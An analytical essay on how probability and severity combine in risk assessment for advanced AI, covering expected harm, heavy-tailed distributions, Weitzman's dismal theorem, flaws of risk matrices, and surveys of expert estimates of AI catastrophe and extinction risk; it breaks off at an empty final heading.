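# Probability, Severity and the Cost of Prevention in Risk Assessment for Advanced AI

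## How likelihood and severity combine into expected harm

Risk assessment means working out what might go wrong with an activity, how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do. Its quantitative form, probabilistic risk assessment, rose to prominence in the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power, chemical plants and other industries where accidents are rare but very damaging. Researchers now want to apply it to advanced AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from older industries for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the quantitative method into a workbook for AI developers and regulators. The possible harms range from faulty products to catastrophes, meaning a million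 deaths or more, with human extinction as the most extreme case. The practical problem is deciding how much to spend now to prevent a harm that may never happen.

Two quantities go into the answer. Likelihood is the probability that an outcome occurs within a stated period, say 2% over the next ten years. Severity is the size of the harm if the outcome does occur, in deaths, money or another stated unit. Multiply the two for every possible outcome, add up the products, and the result is the expected harm:

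expected harm = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Expected harm is the sum of p × L over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of an outcome and L is the loss it causes. Suppose a chemical plant has a 10% chance this year of a leak that kills 5 people and a 1% chance of an explosion that kills 200. Its expected harm for the year is (0.1 × 5) + (0.01 × 200) = 2.5 deaths. "Expected" here means an average weighted by probability, and the most likely result is still that nobody dies.

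The formula also helps to sort what people can do about a harm. Prevention lowers p before the event, for example by inspecting the plant's valves or blocking requests for an AI model's help in designing a virus. Mitigation, such as an evacuation plan or a stock of vaccine, lowers L if the event occurs. Halving either p or L halves the expected harm. Remediation repairs the damage or compensates the victims afterwards. Koessler and Schuett recommend drawing the options as a "bow tie", a diagram of a risk's causes and consequences that marks the controls meant to stop the event and those meant to react to it.

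Suppose one hazard is certain to kill 100 people, a second has a 1% chance of killing 10,000, and a third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 million. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives an expected harm of 100 deaths in all three cases. Someone who goes by expected harm alone should pay the same to remove any of them.

Few people would regard the two hazards as alike, and they have decent reasons. Officials can count the deaths from the certain hazard and see whether a measure against it worked. If the one-in-a-million risk recurred every year, a thousand years of records would almost surely contain no such event. Analysts have to estimate its probability from models and judgement, and a tenfold error would change the expected harm to 10 or 1,000, with no record to correct it. The damage may also differ in kind. A country can lose 100 people and carry on,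 whereas 100 million deaths could bring down the institutions that would have organised the recovery. A defender of expected harm can fairly reply that L could be chosen to count this collapse as well as the deaths, but that would not make up for the lack of records.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) made the classic case against defining risk as probability times consequence in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet of the scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. They consider "probability times consequence" misleading because the product can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent minor loss, and they prefer "probability and consequence". When there are many scenarios, multiplying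 each probability by its damage and adding the results gives only the mean damage, and they think a single number is not enough to communicate a risk. Damage may also need more than one dimension, such as lives and property.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accidents at American nuclear plants, objected that nobody can list every scenario. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category for everything the analysts have not thought of and asking what probability to assign it. There is always some evidence for this estimate, because no such event has happened in all the years of operation so far. The method works better for reactors, with long operating records at many similar plants, than for AI systems that companies replace every few months.

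Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which can apply to something that has never happened. They define the scale with a lottery basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has, before a blind draw, that the coupon will be numbered 632 or less. The same scale can express confidence about a single, unrepeatable event. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives a mission to Mars as an example of such a "one shot" situation. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI are also of this kind. Comparison with the basket explains what these estimates mean but doesn't show whether they are accurate.

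Point 2 of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the "combination" of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Koessler and Schuett trace nearly identical wording to a 2014 text from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, and note that other standards define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" or as the possibility of an undesired event. "Combination" does not have to mean multiplication, so a regulator could take the AI Act's definition to mean either expected harm or something closer to Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

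### The exceedance curve

A full list of scenarios may run to thousands of lines, so analysts draw it as a graph. The horizontal axis of an exceedance curve is the size of the harm, and the height of the curve at each point is the probability of a harm larger than that within the period. Kaplan and Garrick call it the risk curve. To build one, sort the scenarios by severity and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper for insurance actuaries, has a small example in which at most one hurricane can strike in a year:

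| Hurricane | Probability in a year | Loss | Probability of this loss or more | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.3% | 15,000,000 | 0.3% | 45,000 |
| Category 4 | 0.6% | 8,000,000 | 0.9% | 48,000 |
| Category 3 | 1.1% | 5,000,000 | 2.0% | 55,000 |
| Category 2 | 3.0% | 3,000,000 | 5.0% | 90,000 |
| Category 1 | 4.0% | 1,000,000 | 9.0% | 40,000 |

(The fourth column simply adds the probabilities, which is right for storms that exclude one another. The paper uses the formula for independent events and gets 8.7% in the bottom row.)

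The last column adds up to 278,000, which insurers call the average annual loss. This is the expected harm, and it equals the area under the curve. The curve is at 9% for the first million of loss, which contributes 90,000, and at 5% for the next two million, which contributes 100,000. The remaining steps contribute 40,000, 27,000 and 21,000. But 91% of years have no loss, and the rest have a loss of at least a million, so an insurer that kept only the average in reserve could not pay for even the weakest storm in the table. Insurers also quote the reciprocal of the exceedance probability as a "return period". For the Category 5 hurricane it is 1 ÷ 0.003, or about 333 years. This is an average, so two such hurricanes can occur much closer together.

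On such a graph, the three hazards of 100 expected deaths are rectangles of equal area. The certain one has a height of 1 and a width of 100, while the one-in-a-million hazard has a height of one millionth and a width of 100 million. Real hazards give curves that slope down, and some slope so gently (a "heavy tail") that the far right-hand end accounts for much of the area.

Risk curves can cross, which makes them hard to rank. One reactor design might have more small accidents and another more large ones, and Kaplan and Garrick say that neither risk is then simply bigger. An analyst can force a ranking by giving each level of damage a weight and averaging, but only with "a great loss of information". They would rather show the decision-maker both curves and ask whether the preferred design is worth its extra cost. For the same reason, they think no risk can be called acceptable or unacceptable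 without considering the costs and benefits that come with it.

A single curve is also not enough when the probabilities are uncertain. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition is a family of curves, one for each level of confidence, so that an analyst can be 90% sure that harms of a given size occur no more often than the 90% curve shows. For AI, Wisakanto and colleagues use a coarser method. Their assessors place each scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band, each about an order of magnitude wide, because there is no accident record to calculate exact figures from.

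### Repeated and one-off gambles

Insurers can rely on averages because they take the same kind of gamble thousands of times. Under the law of large numbers, the average result over many independent, identical trials is very likely to be close to the expected value. *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* (Zhao) gives the example of a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves no one, while the other saves exactly 400 for certain. Many people would choose the safe response, but if health agencies faced this choice 100 separate times, there is only a 2.8% chance that the risky response would save no more people in total than the safe one.

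The guarantee holds only if the gambles are independent and their stakes add up instead of multiplying. If a single coin toss decided all 100 outbreaks, repetition would not even out the results. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) shows what can happen when stakes multiply. It describes a fair coin that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. The expected result of each toss is 1.05 times current wealth, but one head and one tail leave 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the starting sum, so over a long run wealth shrinks by about 5% a toss. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* has a harsher version, in which the player stakes everything each round and gets back three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. With a fair coin, the expected fortune after ten rounds is about 58 times the original, but the chance of having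 anything left is 1 in 1,024. Human extinction resembles losing this second bet, because there are no later rounds in which to recover the loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that it is unclear why facts about the long run should bear on a choice made only once. There are three useful replies to this objection.

Zhao argues that each decision belongs to a long series of risky choices, made by one person over a lifetime or by everyone collectively. The gambles in the series can all be different. As the series lengthens, the total expected gain grows faster than the spread of possible results, so all but the extraordinarily risk-averse would want to take the option with the higher expected value every time. Zhao argues that anyone who wants this policy should follow it on each occasion. The argument is good for ordinary public policy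 but much weaker for catastrophes, because it excludes any series in which the stakes of one decision far exceed those of all the others. A choice that bears on human extinction seems to be such a decision.

Tomasik (2007), in *Why Maximize Expected Value?*, gives a reply that does not depend on repeated decisions. In the example, 20,000 islanders are dying of a painful disease, and there is a fixed budget for painkillers. A reliable drug would relieve 4,900 of them for certain. A cheaper one, which works half the time, would relieve 5,000 on average. If doses are given out at random, each islander has a 24.5% chance of relief with the reliable drug and a 25% chance with the cheaper one, and so has reason to vote for the cheaper one. Tomasik proves that, in general, a person's chance of being helped is the expected number helped divided by the population. The spread of outcomes does not affect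 this chance, which would still be 25% even if the cheaper doses all worked or all failed together.

Applying the rule to the three hazards gives everyone the same 1 in 80 million chance of dying from each, assuming a world of 8 billion people and victims picked at random. Anyone who cares only about their own survival therefore has no reason to fear one hazard more than another. But the calculation leaves out other things people value, such as the survival of their family or their country, which a single enormous loss threatens in a way that scattered deaths do not.

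The last reply comes from decision theory. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, in one-off choices as much as in repeated ones. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires the axioms. The encyclopedia's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility theory still describes it as the prevailing theory, and lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. A more important limitation here is that utility in the theorem is constructed from a person's preferences and, as Zhao points out, need not rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. Someone who thinks 100 million deaths are more than a million times as bad as 100 deaths can satisfy every axiom. The theorem therefore supports averaging over possible outcomes, but it doesn't show that the quantity averaged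 should be the number of deaths.

Expected deaths therefore seem to be a reasonable default for one-off choices, mainly because of Tomasik's argument, though one that is least secure where the stakes are highest. That is a good reason to consider the curve alongside the average.

### Yearly risks and percentage cuts

Mistakes about the period a probability covers are common and can distort the whole calculation of expected harm. If the risk is 1% every year, the chance of getting through ten years is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904, so the risk over the decade is about 9.6%, slightly less than the 10% that simple addition gives. The gap grows with time. Over a century the risk is about 63%, while addition gives 100%. Leaving out the period is a more serious mistake. If one person means a "10% risk" per decade and another means it per year, the risk over ten years is 10% for the first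 and about 65% for the second.

The other mistake is to confuse an absolute cut in a risk with a relative one. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explained why it was worth joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He wrote that if mathematicians could "reduce the probability of x-risk by 0.1%", where x-risk means extinction by AI, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is right if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%, since 0.001 × the world population of about 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. As with the chemical plant, this is an average, and there is a 99.9% chance that the work makes no difference to whether anyone survives.

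The same words could also describe a relative cut of one thousandth of the current risk. A 10% risk would then fall to 9.99%, and the expected number of lives saved would be 820,000, a tenth of Gowers's figure. If the risk started at 1%, the number would be 82,000. The expected number of lives saved by a relative cut therefore can't be calculated without the starting risk, and people's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by far more than a factor of ten.

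## Why rare, severe outcomes can dominate the calculation

In the chemical plant example, the explosion was a tenth as likely as the leak but accounted for 2 of the 2.5 expected deaths. Whether rare events dominate depends on how quickly probability falls as severity rises. If harms at least ten times as large are a tenth as likely, each tenfold step up in severity adds the same amount to the expected harm. If they are a fifth as likely, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the total depends mostly on the worst outcome the analyst thought to include. If they are a hundredth as likely, each step adds a tenth as much as the one before, and all but the first few hardly matter.

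The Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe incomes, puts this into a formula. The probability that an event causes a harm X greater than x is

P(X > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

where m is the smallest harm that counts and the exponent α sets how fast the probability falls. The mean harm is αm ÷ (α − 1), provided α is greater than 1. At 1 or below the mean is infinite, because the steps never shrink. Adding up the harm from only those events worse than a threshold t, and dividing by the mean, gives their share of the total:

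share of expected harm above t = (m ÷ t)^(α − 1)

Take a hazard whose events each kill at least 1,000 people. A catastrophe, at a million deaths, is then 1,000 times the minimum.

| Exponent α | Mean deaths per event | Probability that an event kills over a million | Share of expected deaths from such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 0.05% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
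| 3 | 1,500 | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |

With an exponent of 1.1, about one event in 2,000 is a catastrophe, and these few events account for half the expected deaths. With an exponent of 3, catastrophes account for only a millionth. Every distribution in the table is heavy-tailed (economists usually say "fat-tailed"), meaning that its tail falls more slowly than an exponential curve. So even among heavy-tailed hazards, the share of expected deaths that comes from catastrophes depends mostly on the exponent.

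### What past averages miss

Suppose an analyst has records of 100 events from the hazard with exponent 1.1. There is a 95% chance that none of them killed more than a million people. In records without such an event, the average is about 5,500 deaths per event, half the true figure, and the analyst cannot tell from the records that it is too low.

Collecting more data improves the average very slowly. With an exponent of 1.1, the variance is infinite, and halving the typical error in the average takes about 2,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for a distribution with finite variance. Estimating the exponent first and calculating the mean from it does not solve the problem. An estimate of 1.1 from 100 events has a 95% margin of error of about 0.2, so the mean could be anything from about 4,000 deaths to infinity.

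A death toll cannot exceed the 8.2 billion people alive. If every outcome beyond that limit is counted as the death of everyone, the mean with an exponent of 1.1 drops from 11,000 deaths to about 9,000, and the share from catastrophes drops from 50% to 39%. Outcomes that kill everyone account for about 2% of the mean. With an exponent of 0.8, the mean drops from infinity to about 117,000, and catastrophes account for nine-tenths of it. That figure depends a good deal on the cap, and would be 15% higher if the world had twice as many people. The cap makes the mean finite, but it may still be large and hard to estimate.

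### The dismal theorem

There may be no limit to how bad a loss can be, even though the number of people who can die is limited. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman built a well-known argument on this possibility, with climate change as the main example, and called the result the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

1. Let C be future consumption after subtracting climate damage, with today's level set at 1. The value of one extra unit of consumption is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to a society whose consumption has fallen to a tenth.
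2. The amount people should give up today for one certain extra unit in the future is the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures, apart from a discount for time. Writing Y for the logarithm of C, this is the average of e^(−ηY).
3. If Y follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a known spread, the average is finite. The probability of a terrible Y falls faster than e^(−ηY) rises.
4. Nobody knows the spread. People have to infer it from a limited number of observations and from whatever they believed beforehand. Averaging over every spread that the evidence leaves open turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has a tail that falls only as a power of the loss.
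5. An exponential eventually outgrows any power. The average is therefore infinite, and it stays infinite for any finite number of observations.

Taken literally, the infinite result means that society should give up nearly everything to reduce the risk. Weitzman avoids this result by setting a minimum level of consumption. The minimum depends on a value for civilisation as a whole, similar to the value of a statistical life (the sum people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided). The formal theorem is that the average grows without limit as this value grows. Weitzman sets it at 1,000 times yearly consumption per head, about ten times the usual estimate for one person, with η at 2. Avoiding a 0.5% chance of the end of civilisation is then worth 83% of consumption. The same formula gives 33% with the usual estimate for one person.

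Step 4 matters most in practice, and a later paper illustrates it. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) fits two probability curves, a Pareto and a normal, to the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For 10°C or more, the Pareto curve gives 1.4% and the normal curve gives 7 in 10 million, a 20,000-fold difference. The two curves are hard to distinguish using data on moderate warming.

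### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus of Yale, who created one of the standard economic models of climate change, thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected first to the infinite value of consumption near zero. Under Weitzman's original formula, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact were 10 to the power of minus one million. No real society behaves like this, and few people think one should (philosophers call such deference to tiny probabilities "fanaticism"). This seems a decisive objection to the infinite value.

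Nordhaus also looked for a dangerously heavy tail in economic history, using output per head in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls of at least 15% turned up in 11% of the ten-year periods. The exponent for these disasters was about 4.2, and Nordhaus calculated that even an exponent of 3 would produce an infinite result only if η were at least 4, more than economists normally observe. I would be wrong to lean on this

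 evidence too heavily, though. For falls of more than 70% the exponent was only 2.36, which by the same formula brings the critical η down to about 3.4. And no collapse of the whole world economy occurred in those decades, so the data cannot show how likely one is.

The theorem also leaves out policies, an objection that deserves more attention than it usually gets. A decision depends on how much an action changes the expected harm. Nordhaus points out that if asteroid risk had an extremely heavy tail but nothing could stop the largest asteroids, that part of the tail would be irrelevant to the choice of policy.

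In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), Robert Pindyck of MIT accepted that the tail might be heavy but limited how valuable an extra unit of consumption could become. He compared a heavy-tailed Pareto curve for warming with a thin-tailed exponential curve. Both give about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more, but the chance of 10°C or more is 4.1% under the Pareto and 0.67% under the exponential. Without a limit, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite under the Pareto curve and 13 under the exponential. But if that value stops rising before warming reaches nearly 10°C, where consumption in the model has already fallen by about 90%, the exponential curve justifies more spending to prevent warming. This is because it puts more probability on moderate warming, with a 22% chance of at least 3°C against 16% for the Pareto. If the value keeps rising up to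 15°C, the Pareto curve can justify far more spending.

Pindyck adds that other possible catastrophes compete with climate change for the same resources. If there were 12 possible catastrophes and avoiding each one seemed worth 10% of GDP on its own, the total would be 120% of GDP, so society would have to spend less on each.

These replies rule out the infinite result, but not Weitzman's warning that removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on a limit nobody knows how to set, as the jump from 33% to 83% shows. Nordhaus suggests checking whether the answer changes as rarer events are included. For building codes near an earthquake fault, planners can calculate the safe distance for a 100-year earthquake, then for a 1,000-year and a 10,000-year one. If the distance levels off, they can stop. If it keeps changing, the decision depends on the tail, and they should say that it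 does.

Weitzman's 2009 paper lists "runaway computer systems" among the few risks that might be comparable to climate change, but treats climate change as more worrying. Weitzman worried less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and past collision rates, and less about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tested countless mutations. Advanced AI has neither a long record nor an obvious natural experiment of this sort, so by Weitzman's criteria it seems a good candidate for a heavy tail.

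### Risk matrices and 1-to-5 scores

The choice of severity scale can also make extreme outcomes count for little. Weitzman extended the damage formula from Nordhaus's climate model to 10°C of warming, well beyond its intended range, and got a loss of only 19% of world output. After two centuries of 2% growth, the world would be 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times. With damage that mild, even a heavy-tailed probability distribution for temperature makes little difference to the calculation.

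Many organisations use a much cruder scale called a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other and a priority in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly selected pairs of hazards. One cause is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. If the top severity band is "over a million deaths", a 5% chance of 2 million deaths falls in the same cell as a 5% chance of 8 billion.

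A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose the line between "unlikely" and "likely" is 10%, and "severe" covers everything from 1,000 to a million deaths. A hazard with an 11% chance of killing 1,100 people and one with a 9% chance of killing 900,000 are both severe, but only the first is likely. The matrix therefore ranks the first higher, although its expected toll is 121 deaths and the second's is 81,000. Catastrophic risks are usually less frequent than milder ones, and Cox found that when hazards follow this pattern, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

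*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends them as a quick way to structure a workshop and start a useful discussion, though he acknowledges that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings. His case is fair for using a matrix to decide what to discuss, but weak for using it to divide a budget between common accidents and catastrophes.

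### The survey of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and the University of Queensland, is the most detailed recent attempt to rank AI risks by likelihood and severity. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts gave estimates only for the risks they knew about, so each risk has between 34 and 163 raters.

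For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

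Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These five had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
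| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

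Mitigation lowered the mean severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each), plus power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment (11% each). All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance. The chance fell most where it was initially high, perhaps because those risks are easier to reduce or because they had further to fall.

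The experts rated AI users and the affected public as most vulnerable, and information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors. They rated the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as most responsible for acting. They agreed less about priorities. When they were asked to name their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% included the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

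The mean severities in the table are almost identical, while the chances of catastrophe run from 12.8% to 21.5%. An example on the study's online dashboard, MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, helps explain why. It gives a risk a 20% chance of being negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic, for a mean severity of 2.55. With invented death tolls of 0, 0, 50, 100,000 and 1 million for the five levels, the expected toll is about 65,000.

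Moving five percentage points from minor to catastrophic raises the score to only 2.70, but it increases expected deaths by roughly three quarters, to about 115,000. Moving 15 points from minor to substantial also gives 2.70, yet adds fewer than eight expected deaths. The dashboard's other measure, the chance of at least substantial harm, is even more misleading. It rises from 50% to 55% for the first change and to 65% for the second, so the chart would show the less deadly change as more urgent. The problem comes from the equal spacing of the levels, and readers can avoid it by using the chances of catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues report separately.

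The survey's 21.5% chance of catastrophe could include outcomes that kill nobody, because a $100 billion loss also counts as catastrophic. The survey did not measure how much of the 21.5% involved deaths, yet Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". Treating a $100 billion loss as equivalent to a million deaths values each death at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, and that a $50 billion loss falls into a gap between severe and catastrophic.

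They also warn against combining the 18 probabilities to get a high chance of at least one catastrophe. The risks overlap and probably rise and fall together, and nobody estimated their joint probability. People worried about AI may have been more willing to take part, and experts in a field often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Each expert could imagine a different package of "pragmatic mitigations", and the survey did not cover what any measure would cost or how well it would work. The survey can therefore help rank dangers but not show where money would do the most good.

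### Is extinction worse than its death toll?

The survey's top level runs from a million deaths to the death of everyone. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

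Parfit's claim that going from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone is worse than going from peace to the 99% war depends on the value of humanity's future. If only deaths counted, the claim would be wrong, because in today's world the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the total war only 82 million more. But the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% could eliminate nearly all of human history. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness, and people who care more about science, art or moral progress would regret the lost achievements in those areas.

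The main objection is that people who never exist lose nothing. Jan Narveson (1973), in *Moral Problems of Population*, held that morality favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating new people who would be happy. On this view, extinction is terrible because people die and everything they cared about is ruined, but the missing future lives don't in themselves make it worse. But most people think it wrong to create a child whose life will be nothing but misery. If that child's suffering counts against creating it, defenders of this view need to explain why a happy child's happiness doesn't count in favour.

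Even those who agree with Parfit need two further assumptions. The first is that the survivors of the 99% war would recover, since a permanent collapse would lose much of the same future. The second is that this future would contain more good than harm, since otherwise losing it would not be bad.

Whether future lives count can change the arithmetic more than any plausible revision of the probabilities. If extinction would prevent 800 billion future lives, and those lives count equally with present ones, extinction is about 100 times as bad as the deaths alone. In the capped Pareto example with exponent 1.1, outcomes that kill everyone account for about 2% of the expected deaths. With 100 times the weight, they account for about 70% of the expected harm.

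## How far estimates of catastrophic AI risk can be trusted

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the risk from AI by well-known figures, ranging from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, estimates 20%. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others are for a permanent loss of human power, which explains part of the spread. Surveys and forecasting tournaments remove this source of variation by asking many people the same question, but a good deal of disagreement remains.

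### Surveys and tournaments

In the best-known survey, conducted in October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

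The estimates varied with the wording of the question. A version limited to the next 100 years had a mean of 14.4%. Another version asked only about disasters caused by human inability to control AI. Its median was 10%, double that of the broader question, even though a narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different respondents answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many had no settled number in mind.

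Only about 15% of the invited researchers replied, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and researchers with that view were three times as likely to reply as the rest, their share among all those invited would be about 18%. A threefold difference seems high, though, for a survey that was presented as being about progress in AI.

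The choice of respondents can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll in which the audience of an event at Harvard answered a lightly adapted version of the 2023 question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. These people had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced a lot since 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more demanding method in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It involved 169 forecasters over four months, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). About half were experts in various risks and the rest were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants could earn money by persuading one another. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded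 participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

| Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Harvard event audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 40–60% |

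Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk at 12% or higher, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or lower. Few participants changed their minds over months of argument.

Newer work has not narrowed the range of estimates. The 2025 Delphi study gave most of its risks a double-digit chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, though it also counted non-deadly catastrophes. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). In another recent survey, more than half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That is a policy preference, which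 someone could hold whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 50%.

### What the errors about AI progress show

Forecasts of extinction can't be checked for decades, but many forecasts of AI progress can already be checked. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

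Todd, whose forecasts were among the more bullish, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The median respondent in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even that summer, top human and AI forecasters gave this only a 5% chance of happening within the year.

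Forecasters have a better record over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 12.6 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. Their misses were modest, but they mostly underestimated progress, which is the same direction of error Todd found.

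To see what this means for extinction, split the estimate in two:

P(extinction) = P(AI becomes powerful enough) × P(extinction, if it does)

A superforecaster who put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% might have reached that figure from a 50% chance of powerful enough AI by 2100 and a 0.76% chance that such AI kills everyone. If progress since then made powerful AI certain, the estimate would rise to 0.76%, about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%. The forecaster would go higher only if they thought such AI was more dangerous, and scores on mathematics tests are little evidence of that. Fast progress may well make it more dangerous by leaving less time for safety work. However, Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. Real-world effects, which would include extinction, have lagged behind test scores.

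The errors weaken the case for preferring superforecasters to AI experts on this subject. They justify raising the superforecasters' estimate, but not by any particular amount.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

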